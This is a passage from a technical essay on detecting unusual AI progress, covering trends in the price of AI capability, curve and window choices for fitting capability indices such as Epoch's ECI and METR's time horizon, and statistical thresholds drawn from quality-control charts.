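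The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The price falls 75× a year at first, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. Gundlach and colleagues found a related pattern, in which prices fell faster for higher scores. Prices fell 31× a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× a year for the lowest. A baseline of 13× a year will therefore tend to raise false alarms both for new capabilities, whose prices fall faster, and for old ones, whose prices fall more slowly.

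Single examples can be far from the average. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for $0.0004. The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) puts the fall at about 30-fold in a year on another measure of task price, Artificial Analysis's cost per task.

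### The average price across the market

All of these series follow the cheapest models, but many customers use others. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how posted prices changed across the whole market, using a regression of this form:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

Zhu estimated capability as a single score from 64 benchmarks, much as Epoch does for the ECI. The month effects measure how prices change for models of equal capability. Zhu refitted the regression in overlapping 13-month windows and joined the results.

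From January 2025 to July 2026, the token price at a given capability fell by about 1.7× a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 1.1× to 2.4×. An index that tracks each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, fell by only 1.07× a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price, so this index misses the improvement.

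The 1.7× and 13× figures are compatible because the lowest cost of reaching a given score can fall very quickly while most models on sale stay priced well above that minimum. Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price captures all activity.

Zhu's estimate also shows how a revision can change a price baseline. The first version of the paper included one more month, August 2026, and reported a fall of 0.73 in logs, or 2.1× a year. The August prices came from live web pages, while those for all earlier months came from archived copies. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The index had fallen because the source changed, so the current version stops in July. Anyone who fitted a baseline to the archived months and tested August against it could have mistaken the change of source for a sudden drop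 in price.

The estimate also depends on which benchmarks make up the capability scale. Zhu's audit flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but lowered the central estimate of the price fall to about 1.4× a year. The estimate changed because a price index uses the distances between models' capabilities as well as their order, and those distances shifted. However, under Zhu's pre-specified error treatment, the slowdown could be due to chance.

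The first version also claimed that the price of completed tasks seemed to have stopped falling. Over the months that a seven-month window could cover, the log token price fell by 0.51 a year while the log task price rose by 0.47. With a 13-month window, the task price fell, and faster than the token price. Zhu treated only the gap between the two rates on the shorter window as established, and the interval for that gap barely excluded zero.

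The current version withdraws the result. The new estimates are a rise of 0.79 with the shorter window and a fall of 0.48 with the longer one, and both intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The data are insufficient to determine whether the average task price rose or fell. A builder who used the first version's finding as a baseline would have expected flat task prices and could have mistaken an ordinary fall for a divergence.

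### The cost of running the best model

The price of a fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year. Each new record tended to need a larger model or a longer answer, and the added cost outweighed the fall in token prices. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the total cost rises tenfold.

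The rise is less certain than the fall, because the paper's samples of record-holders contain only five to seven models per benchmark. The difference in direction still matters for an alarm. If someone applies a baseline that falls 5× to 10× a year to the best model's running cost, which rises 3× to 18× a year, the observed cost after one year will be 15 to 180 times the expected cost, even though both trends have continued as before.

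### Profit margins and hardware

A price includes the seller's profit. If serving a million tokens costs a company $0.20 and it charges $1, its margin is 80%. Cutting the margin to 50% lowers the price to $0.40, a 2.5-fold fall with no technical change. Companies can also sell below cost for a while, and list prices leave out discounts for large customers.

Open-weight models offer a partial check on whether prices are falling because margins are shrinking. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. In Gundlach's data, their prices fell more slowly than those of the full set of models, especially on the mathematics test (4.7× against 11.7× a year). This suggests that shrinking margins explain part of the overall fall, although the intervals overlap.

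Gundlach and colleagues separated hardware from better methods by dividing the decline for open-weight models by the yearly fall in hardware costs. They attribute the remaining decline, about 3× a year, to algorithmic efficiency. They took hardware costs to fall 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But the title of the Epoch analysis they cite refers to performance per dollar improving by 30%, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That would raise the GPQA Diamond figure from 3.2× to 3.5×, which is a small change compared with its interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

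A steady hardware trend is also a poor guide to any particular year. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Phillips reports that token prices fell that year while the cost of renting AI chips rose. If rents rise while tokens get cheaper, providers must be accepting lower margins, serving tokens more efficiently or selling a different mix of models. Dividing the fall in token prices by an assumed fall in hardware costs would then understate the combined effect of these other causes.

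### A $10 task that now costs $0.50

Suppose a task cost $10 a year ago and now costs $0.50 at the same quality. Whether that twentyfold drop is fast or slow depends on how fast the price was expected to fall.

| Expected annual decline | Expected price now | Observed price compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range) | $2.00 | 4 times cheaper |
| 10× (high end of that range) | $1.00 | 2 times cheaper |
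| 13× (Roodman and Bye) | $0.77 | 1.5 times cheaper |
| 50× (Epoch AI's median for token prices) | $0.20 | 2.5 times dearer |
| 200× (Epoch AI's median since January 2024) | $0.05 | 10 times dearer |

The residual changes sign at 20×. Someone using any of the first three baselines would report that AI is getting cheaper unusually fast, while someone using either of the last two would report a slowdown.

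The last two rows also compare a task price with a baseline for token prices, and this mismatch can reverse the sign of the divergence. Suppose the token price fell 80-fold, but the model now uses four times as many tokens per task, so the task price fell only 20-fold. Against Epoch's 50× baseline, the token price is 1.6 times lower than expected, while the task price looks 2.5 times higher.

The age of the capability can also change whether $0.50 is cheap or expensive. If AI first became able to do the task a year ago, Roodman and Bye's initial rate of 75× would predict a cost of $0.13, so $0.50 would be expensive. For a capability already two years old, their rate of 4.7× would predict $2.13, so $0.50 would be cheap.

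The choice of benchmark can determine whether there is a divergence. A price of $0.50 is outside Gundlach and colleagues' interval for GPQA Diamond, which gives an expected price between $0.87 and $4.08, but it is inside their interval for the mathematics test, $0.39 to $1.90. These intervals cover only the average trend. Individual tasks vary more, so an alarm for a single task needs a wider range.

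### Matching the price to the question

Someone who wants to know when AI will become cheaper than human labour should track the price of a task at a fixed quality, including the cost of input, retries and checking, and compare it with prices for capabilities of a similar age. Someone checking whether technical progress is speeding up should track the task price of open-weight models and record chip rental prices separately. The cost of running the best model is useful for studying who can afford the newest capabilities. The price per token is enough only if the number and mix of tokens per task stay the same.

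An unexpected fall in the price of a fixed test score means that buyers can get the same result for less, whether because of better methods, cheaper hardware, lower margins or a small model trained to do well on that test. It does not show that the best models have improved, because the score is held constant. A stalled price is just as ambiguous because models may still be improving, as when Phi 4 scored much higher than its predecessor at almost the same price.

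But prices can help show how much of a rise in capability is associated with higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues compared score trends on GPQA Diamond with and without adjusting for the cost of the run. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year without the adjustment and by 0.68 with it, so about half the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The adjustment made no difference among the seven record-holders alone, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and price.

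## Fitting capability trends over time: curve, window and scale

Fitting a baseline that predicts capability from time requires choosing a curve, a start date for the data and a scale for capability. Any of these choices can create an apparent speed-up or hide a real one.

### Eight curves and four measures of capability

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the broadest comparison of curves, uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

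Epoch tried eight curves for each measure. One was a single straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning models and all others. A third used two joined lines, but only if a breakpoint (a date when the slope changes) improved the fit enough to justify the extra constants. The other five bend upwards, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

A curve with more adjustable constants nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how far the curve's predictions missed the scores of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This "expanding window" test resembles an alarm, which also compares new models with a curve fitted to older ones.

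On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

Suppose, for example, that an index has risen by 28 points in two years. A straight line of 14 points a year fits that rise, as does a curve that steepens steadily from 12 points a year to 16.

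| Years since the start | Straight line | Steepening curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| 2 (end of the data) | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 45 | +3 |
| 4 | 56 | 64 | +8 |

The two never differ by more than a point over the period with data, which is less than the measurement error for most models' ECI scores. Two years later they differ by 8 points. The choice between them therefore matters little for an alarm that extrapolates only a few months ahead, but a lot for one that uses a two-year-old fit.

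Epoch's test also benefits from hindsight. Each fit excludes later scores, but the people who chose the eight curves already knew that reasoning models mattered. The first ECI forecasts in the test use data up to June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Someone building an alarm then would have had no reason to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's rules may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a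 program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The faster trend may therefore not apply to tasks whose results are harder to check.

### Which models to include

Epoch repeated the whole analysis with four ways of selecting the data:

- models that beat every earlier score when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants
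- the best score available on each day, held flat between records
- the best score on each day, with a straight line drawn between one record and the next

Each selection has its own bias. In a series of records, a model whose score is 3 points too high by chance can keep the next few models out of the data. Developers also release models more often than before, which can look like faster progress. Suppose the technology improves by a steady 10 points a year, and developers switch from one release a year to one a month. With yearly releases, the best available model is on average six months old, so a series held flat between records runs about 5 points behind the technology. With monthly releases, it runs only 0.4 points behind. The series therefore gains an extra 4.6 points during the switch, although the technology has not improved any faster. Drawing lines between the records removes most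 of this effect.

Epoch's main conclusions held under all four selections. The frequency of releases alone is therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration.

### April or September 2024

Epoch has published two other fits to the ECI, and the start of this report used their slopes as baselines for GPT-6 Astra. These fits put the change at different dates.

| Fit | Models used | Date of the change | Slope before | Slope after |
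|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two joined lines | 17 record-setters, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 10 and 13 record-setters, March 2023 to June 2026 | September 2024, by definition | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

For the joined lines, Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the one with the smallest squared error. It then compared that fit with a single line, using two standard scores that penalise extra constants. The fit with a breakpoint scored better on both, with odds of 13.5 to 1 on the first and 5.7 to 1 on the second. When Epoch refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, the breakpoint still scored better in 90% of cases on the first score and about 80% on the second. The date of the change is much less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval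 from March 2023 to August 2024.

That interval ends just before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. This does not rule them out as a cause, because joined lines have to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. According to the trend values that Epoch AI published with the separate lines, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two cross in early February 2024. To follow both trends, joined lines have to bend near that crossing, months before any reasoning model existed, so the April date is compatible with a change in September.

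The non-reasoning models' scores complicate this explanation. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5, so the slope of 6 averages a flat year and a fast one. Splitting the period at the end of the flat year exaggerates the contrast, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Even so, non-reasoning models also seem to have started improving faster, which suggests that reasoning was not the only cause. Epoch notes that developers adopted longer answers and more reinforcement learning at around the same time, so the label "reasoning model" covers several changes.

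The disputed date hardly changes the forecast for GPT-6 Astra, but it affects what an alarm's owner can say about the cause and when the data for a new baseline should start.

### How the window sets the rate

METR's time horizon shows how much a fitted trend can depend on its starting date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three windows, all from the same set of estimates, except that the longest window uses older values for models from before 2023. The table projects each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. The last column shows how a hypothetical model released exactly a year later with a horizon of 48 hours would compare with each baseline.

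| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Expected horizon, 24 November 2026 | Residual of a 48-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours | 1.3 doublings above |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours | 0.4 doublings above |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 93 hours | 1.0 doubling below |

The same model could count as a striking acceleration, roughly on trend or a slowdown, depending on which fitted trend is the baseline. Later corrections to METR's series hardly changed the two longer-run doubling times, which are about 188 and 129 days in a chart by Poleg based on newer results.

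A short window follows recent changes more closely but gives a less certain slope. For models spread evenly over the window, the standard error of the slope is roughly

(s / T) × √(12 / n)

where s is the typical scatter of models around the line, T is the length of the window in years and n is the number of models. If developers release models at a steady rate, halving the window also halves n, and the error grows 2.8-fold.

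Suppose the horizon truly doubles every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year, and four models a year set records, scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. With a four-year window, the standard error is 0.11 doublings a year, so the estimated doubling time will usually fall between 126 and 136 days. With a one-year window, the standard error is 0.87, and the estimate will usually fall between 100 and 190 days. Someone who refits a one-year baseline every few months could therefore report large changes in speed when there were none.

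METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both of the other estimates. But METR calculated it by resampling tasks and runs, so it does not account for the possibility that a different set of models would have given a different slope. METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

Both endpoints of a projection should come from the same dated edition of the data. GPT-5 has a horizon of 138 minutes in METR's older edition and 214 in the newer one. Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, has a horizon of 289 minutes in the older edition and 320 in the newer one. Using the newer edition for both models gives a doubling time of 188 days. Combining GPT-5's older figure with Opus 4.5's newer one cuts that to 90 days. Two models are too few to establish a rate in either case.

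The longest window soon gave a poor forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made only a month earlier felt much too conservative. In METR's later, corrected estimates, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days after it, has one of 719 minutes. The three doubling times would have predicted 379, 431 and 519 minutes for Opus 4.6, all below METR's estimate. However, estimates of horizons this long rest on few tasks. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them.

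### Two revisions in the UK's cyber estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had to revise a similar baseline. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. It adds that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

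AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. A year of growth would raise that to 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. A model with a 90-minute horizon at that point would be well above the first baseline but slightly below the second.

AISI describes the drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration. The post gives a starting date only for the second estimate, so part of the drop could come from a difference in window. That effect can be large. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months for data since 2019 and 5.7 months for data since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

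AISI's second estimate does not depend heavily on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data at the same level of reliability. These checks make 4.7 months a reasonable description of the period before Mythos Preview, but AISI does not claim that the two later models belong to a new trend.

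### Index points have no natural unit

Every doubling time and slope above assumes that equal distances on the scale mean equal amounts of progress, which may not be true of a capability index. If one model scores 140 and another 150, we can be fairly confident that the second is better, but much less confident that the gap between them represents the same amount of progress as the gap between 120 and 130.

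The spacing between models' ECI scores comes from the index's S-shaped formula, which assumes that the same curve, shifted and stretched, describes every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions. Another S-shaped curve could fit the results about as well but space the models differently. That would change the slopes of the fitted trends, though the order of the models would stay nearly the same.

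A monotone rescaling, which changes the spacing of scores but keeps their order, can remove the 2024 acceleration. The best ECI at the breakpoint was about 127. Stretching the scale below 127 by a factor of 15/8 turns a trend of 8 points a year followed by 15 into a steady 15 points a year. The models keep the same ranking, and the benchmark results do not show which version of the scale is right.

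The same thing happens with real data. The next table shows the progress of three OpenAI models on four scales. The models come from the dataset Epoch used to estimate its breakpoint. The first interval, from GPT-4 to o1, lasted 21 months, and the second, from o1 to GPT-5, lasted about 8.

| Scale | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5 | Yearly gain, first interval | Yearly gain, second interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
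| ECI | 125.8 | 142.3 | 150.0 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 1.3× |
| Doublings of the time horizon since GPT-4 | 0 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.7× |
| Average score on METR's tasks | 36% | 56% | 70% | 11 points | 22 points | 1.9× |
| Time horizon in minutes | 5.4 | 39 | 137 | 19 | 154 | 8× |

The models rank in the same order on all four scales, and progress accelerates on each, but the acceleration ranges from 1.3-fold to 8-fold. Saying that progress "nearly doubled in speed" is therefore meaningless without naming the scale.

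The time horizon has the same problem, even though minutes are a natural unit, because it measures tasks by how long people need for them, not by how hard they are for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. METR's usual method assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, which predicted held-out data better, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A thirty-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for an AI than a three-minute one, but the same tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours makes a task much harder.

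The same number of doublings can thus reflect very different amounts of progress. In METR's newer edition, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has one of 60 minutes. The leading models crossed the flat stretch in the time between those two releases, and that time includes the whole period in which Epoch and METR see the trend change. Nguyen and Fithian's result concerns how much progress a given multiple represents, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

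The choice of scale can reverse a forecast. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of its horizons, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same horizons in minutes. They found that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. On a scale of minutes, the longest horizons dominate the fit. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds about 190 to the squared error, while overestimating GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds only 29. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error counts far more.

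Their S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR had minimised a different error. They also give a reason to expect a slowdown. If overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, the total can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. Anyone who extends the exponential is therefore assuming further breakthroughs as important as reasoning.

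### A possible flaw shared by both measures

Epoch treated the similar acceleration in METR's time horizon as support for its ECI finding. That support is weaker if the same flaw affects both measures, and one plausibly does.

Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are especially good at. As such benchmarks gain weight in the index, its single dimension increasingly measures the newest models' strengths, and their scores rise faster than their general ability. METR's suite similarly combines two kinds of task. In the edition that Ge and colleagues used, 66 of the 170 tasks were small pieces of software work, and most of the others were much longer. A long task requires many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate. If a model gets each step right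 90% of the time, it completes ten steps 35% of the time. At 95%, it completes them 60% of the time. Steady improvement could then look like a sudden speed-up once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

In both cases, the bend would come when tests of longer reasoning took over from simpler ones. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark and showed no bend, which fits this explanation. The result fits Epoch's explanation equally well, because developers had not trained their models for the benchmark's unusual rules. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch confirms that METR's scale is uneven in the relevant range, but it does not show that the unevenness caused the acceleration.

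Refitting the ECI with only benchmarks that existed before 2024 would help separate the two explanations. If the bend disappeared, the newer benchmarks would be the likely cause. If it remained, the case for a real change would be stronger, although many of the older benchmarks are so easy that they don't distinguish the latest models from one another. Until someone does this, the agreement between the two measures should count for less than two independent confirmations would.

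### What forecasts on a fixed scale can test

The best reply to the objection about units is that an alarm can work with an imperfect scale, as long as the scale stays the same and there is a forecast made in advance to compare with the result.

Rescaling cannot change the outcome of such a test if the new scale keeps scores in the same order. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 fell inside Epoch AI's interval of 162.0 to 170.8. On a scale that equals 1 for GPT-5 and doubles with every 5 ECI points, the interval runs from 5.3 to 17.9, and Astra's score of 10.6 is still inside it.

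A result that falls outside the interval also stays outside it however the scores are rescaled. In December 2024, the 90% interval around Epoch's non-reasoning line ran from about 129 to 139, and OpenAI's o1 scored above it, at 142.7. Its smaller predecessor o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September, when the upper limit was 137.8, so it would not have set off an alarm. Epoch calculated these intervals afterwards, using models released as late as February 2025, so an alarm running at the time would have used somewhat different limits.

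Tests of this kind can also rule out a curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when its growth stops speeding up. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, so their curve should level off at roughly 200. They did not present it as a forecast, but it can be checked against later models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in the same edition of METR's data, although its interval was wide enough to include 200. Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes in a different edition, but revisions between editions have been far too small to explain that gap. The plateau near 200 minutes therefore did not happen, though an S-curve with a later and higher ceiling remains possible.

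The reply is incomplete because the forecast itself depends on the scale. Straight lines fitted to the ECI and to a rescaled version of it give different forecast intervals, and a new model may fall inside one and outside the other. A builder can choose between them by comparing how accurate their past forecasts were, provided that all the errors are measured on the same scale. With only a dozen or so record-setting models, though, several combinations of curve and scale will have similar accuracy.

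Forecasts can therefore justify saying that new models have departed from their predecessors' trend on a particular index, but not that AI capability itself is growing 90% faster, because that figure would change with the spacing of the scale. An alarm should include which forecast interval a model fell outside and what usually accompanies a gap of that size, such as a doubling of the time horizon for every 5 ECI points.

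The test also stops working when the tasks are too easy to measure a model's horizon. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Adding harder tasks would make measurement possible again, but it would change the scale on which AISI made its forecast.

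## Setting a threshold when the baseline is uncertain

An alarm's threshold is the largest residual that its builder will accept as ordinary. If the builder sets it using only how far past models lie from the fitted line, the alarm will sound too often, because the line is itself an estimate. A small error in the line's slope hardly matters among the models used for the fit, but the resulting forecast error grows with every month that the line is extended.

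### The prediction interval

A prediction interval allows for the scatter of the points and for the uncertainty of the line. For a straight line fitted to n points, it is

ŷ ± q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

- ŷ is the score that the line predicts for a model released on date x₀.
- s is the scatter of past points around the line: the square root of the sum of their squared residuals divided by n − 2.
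- xᵢ are the release dates of the past models, and x̄ is their average.
- q sets how rare alarms should be. It comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution because s is also an estimate.

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for the error in the height of the line, and the last term for the error in its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance between the new model's date and the average date.

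In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, ten reasoning models set ECI records, from o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6) to GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 (156.2). A line fitted to those ten rises by 13.1 points a year, with a scatter of 1.06 points. For a 90% interval, q is 1.86. The average release date is 29 June 2025, and the squared distances from it, in years, add up to 1.82. A year after the last model, x₀ is 1.60 years from the average date, so the square root is √(1 + 0.10 + 1.41) = 1.58, with the slope (1.41) contributing more uncertainty than the scatter (1). The interval is then 3.1 points either way.

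| Time after the last model | Predicted ECI | Threshold from scatter alone | Threshold from the prediction interval | False-alarm rate of the scatter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 162.7 | ±1.7 | ±2.6 | 25% |
| 12 months | 169.3 | ±1.7 | ±3.1 | 33% |

The builder who used scatter alone to set the threshold wanted a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the actual rate is 25% after six months and more than 30% after a year.

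Four later models show how the two thresholds would have worked in practice.

| Model | Predicted | Observed | Residual | Prediction-interval threshold | Which threshold it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.2 | 158.6 | +1.3 | 2.3 | Neither |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159.0 | 161.7 | +2.7 | 2.4 | Both |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 160.7 | 162.5 | +1.8 | 2.5 | Scatter only |
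| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 163.8 | 167 | +3.2 | 2.7 | Both |

Using the prediction interval removes one of the three alarms. The other two are weaker evidence of a speed-up than they look, because all four residuals are measured from the same line. If that line's slope is too low, every later model will tend to lie above it.

The formula also holds only if new scores are as precise as old ones, and they are not. Epoch's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 5.9 points wide for GPT-5.5 Pro. The wider interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, well above the past scatter of 1.06. Using 1.8 for the new model's scatter raises the threshold for GPT-5.5 Pro to 3.6 points, which the model does not exceed. If Astra's score is equally imprecise, its threshold rises to 3.8 points, and Astra does not exceed that either.

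### Evidence from quality control

Factories have dealt with this problem since 1924, when Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart. An engineer measures a product at regular intervals and flags any result more than three standard deviations from the average. If the engineer knows the true average and standard deviation, and the results follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 ordinary results causes a false alarm. In practice, the engineer has to estimate the average and standard deviation from a reference sample, which serves as the baseline.

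Small reference samples raise the false-alarm rate. In *Effect of Total Sample Size on Level of Significance*, a 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan and Savage found false-alarm rates between 1% and 2% for charts that start with only three or four groups of 10 to 20 measurements. Part of their explanation is the prediction-interval formula without its slope term. With three groups, error in the average widens the typical gap between a new result and the centre line, so a limit of three standard deviations works like one of 2.6.

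The usual advice was to estimate control limits from 20 to 30 samples of five. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, calculated that 30 such samples give a false-alarm rate of 0.378%, which is 40% too high. In his simulations, charts with limits estimated from 100 single measurements ran for an average of 574 points before a false alarm, compared with the 370 expected with the true limits. Yet short runs were also more common. Charts whose limits happen to be too wide may run for thousands of points without a false alarm, which raises the average, while those with limits that are too narrow give frequent false alarms. Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, consider the average run confusing for this kind of chart and focus on the rate of false signals instead.

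Quesenberry recommended at least 300 single measurements, but his charts closely matched the ideal only with about 2,000. In *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020) argue that even his recommendation is far too low, because it ignores how much the limits vary from one engineer's sample to another's. For charts that monitor variability, they cite a finding that the requirement is often closer to several thousand.

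Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht calculated in *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̅ Control Chart* that, among engineers who estimate the scatter from ten samples of two measurements, one in twenty will by chance get a false-alarm rate above 6%, or 22 times the intended rate. The ten ECI records are comparable, because those samples give ten degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter and a line fitted through ten points leaves eight. Under the same formula, one in twenty people who set a 10% alarm with eight degrees of freedom would get a false-alarm rate above 34%. Jardim and colleagues assumed that the engineer knows the true average, so an error in the fitted line would be an additional problem.

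*Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) reviews the literature on estimated limits. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) gives the general conclusion that the reference sample must often be very large before a chart performs as designed. It adds that estimating scatter takes far more data than estimating an average. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon) found that estimating the limits can make charts that average recent results both more prone to false alarms and less sensitive to real changes.

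No capability index has 300 record-setting models, so the builder of an AI alarm cannot solve the problem by collecting more data. Does and colleagues favour widening the limits until most users, say 95%, get no more false alarms than intended. For the ten ECI records, that would raise the threshold from 1.7 points to 3.0, counting only scatter around the line and not error in the line itself. With the wider limit, the alarm would also miss more real changes.

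### Alarms on a ratio of slopes

An alarm can also compare rates of progress and sound when the new slope is at least twice the old one, as Anthropic's twofold threshold does. This test divides the new slope by the baseline slope, so an error in the baseline slope is an error in the denominator.

Epoch's two joined lines have slopes of about 8 and 15 ECI points a year, a ratio of 1.9. With the later slope held at 15, the ratio is 2.5 at the low end of the earlier slope's range (6) and 1.4 at the high end (11). Whether a twofold increase triggers an alarm therefore depends on how fast models improved before 2024, even if the recent rate is fixed. Underestimating the earlier slope also changes the ratio more than overestimating it, since setting it 2 points too low adds 0.6 while setting it 3 points too high subtracts only 0.5.

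It is easier to judge the uncertainty if the builder avoids dividing. "The new slope is more than twice the old one" means that new slope − 2 × old slope is above zero. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(SE_new² + 4 × SE_old²)

where SE_new and SE_old are the standard errors of the two slopes. An error in the old slope counts twice as much as an equal error in the new one.

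A ratio above 2 can be used to test whether progress has sped up at all or whether its rate has at least doubled. The second claim needs much stronger evidence. If the true rate has exactly doubled, the estimated slope is as likely to fall short of double as to exceed it, so an alarm set to trigger at an estimated ratio of 2 will miss the change about half the time. More data would not lower this miss rate, because the threshold equals the true ratio.

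### How long detection takes

An alarm on slopes needs several releases after a change before it can measure the new slope. Suppose the baseline is 14 points a year and models scatter around their trend by 1.5 points. The rough formula used earlier for the standard error of a slope is too inaccurate for so few releases. For n releases spread evenly over T years, the exact version is

(1.5 / T) × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

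The standard error of the slope is 4.0 points a year with four releases in six months, and 1.8 with six releases in a year. Suppose the alarm sounds when the new slope is more than two standard errors above 14 points a year. A single test then gives a false alarm about 2% of the time.

| Releases since the change | Time covered | Standard error | Slope that sets off the alarm | Chance of catching a rise to 21 | Chance of catching a rise to 28 |
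|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 4.0 | 22.0 | 40% | 93% |
| 5 | 9 months | 2.5 | 19.1 | 78% | over 99% |
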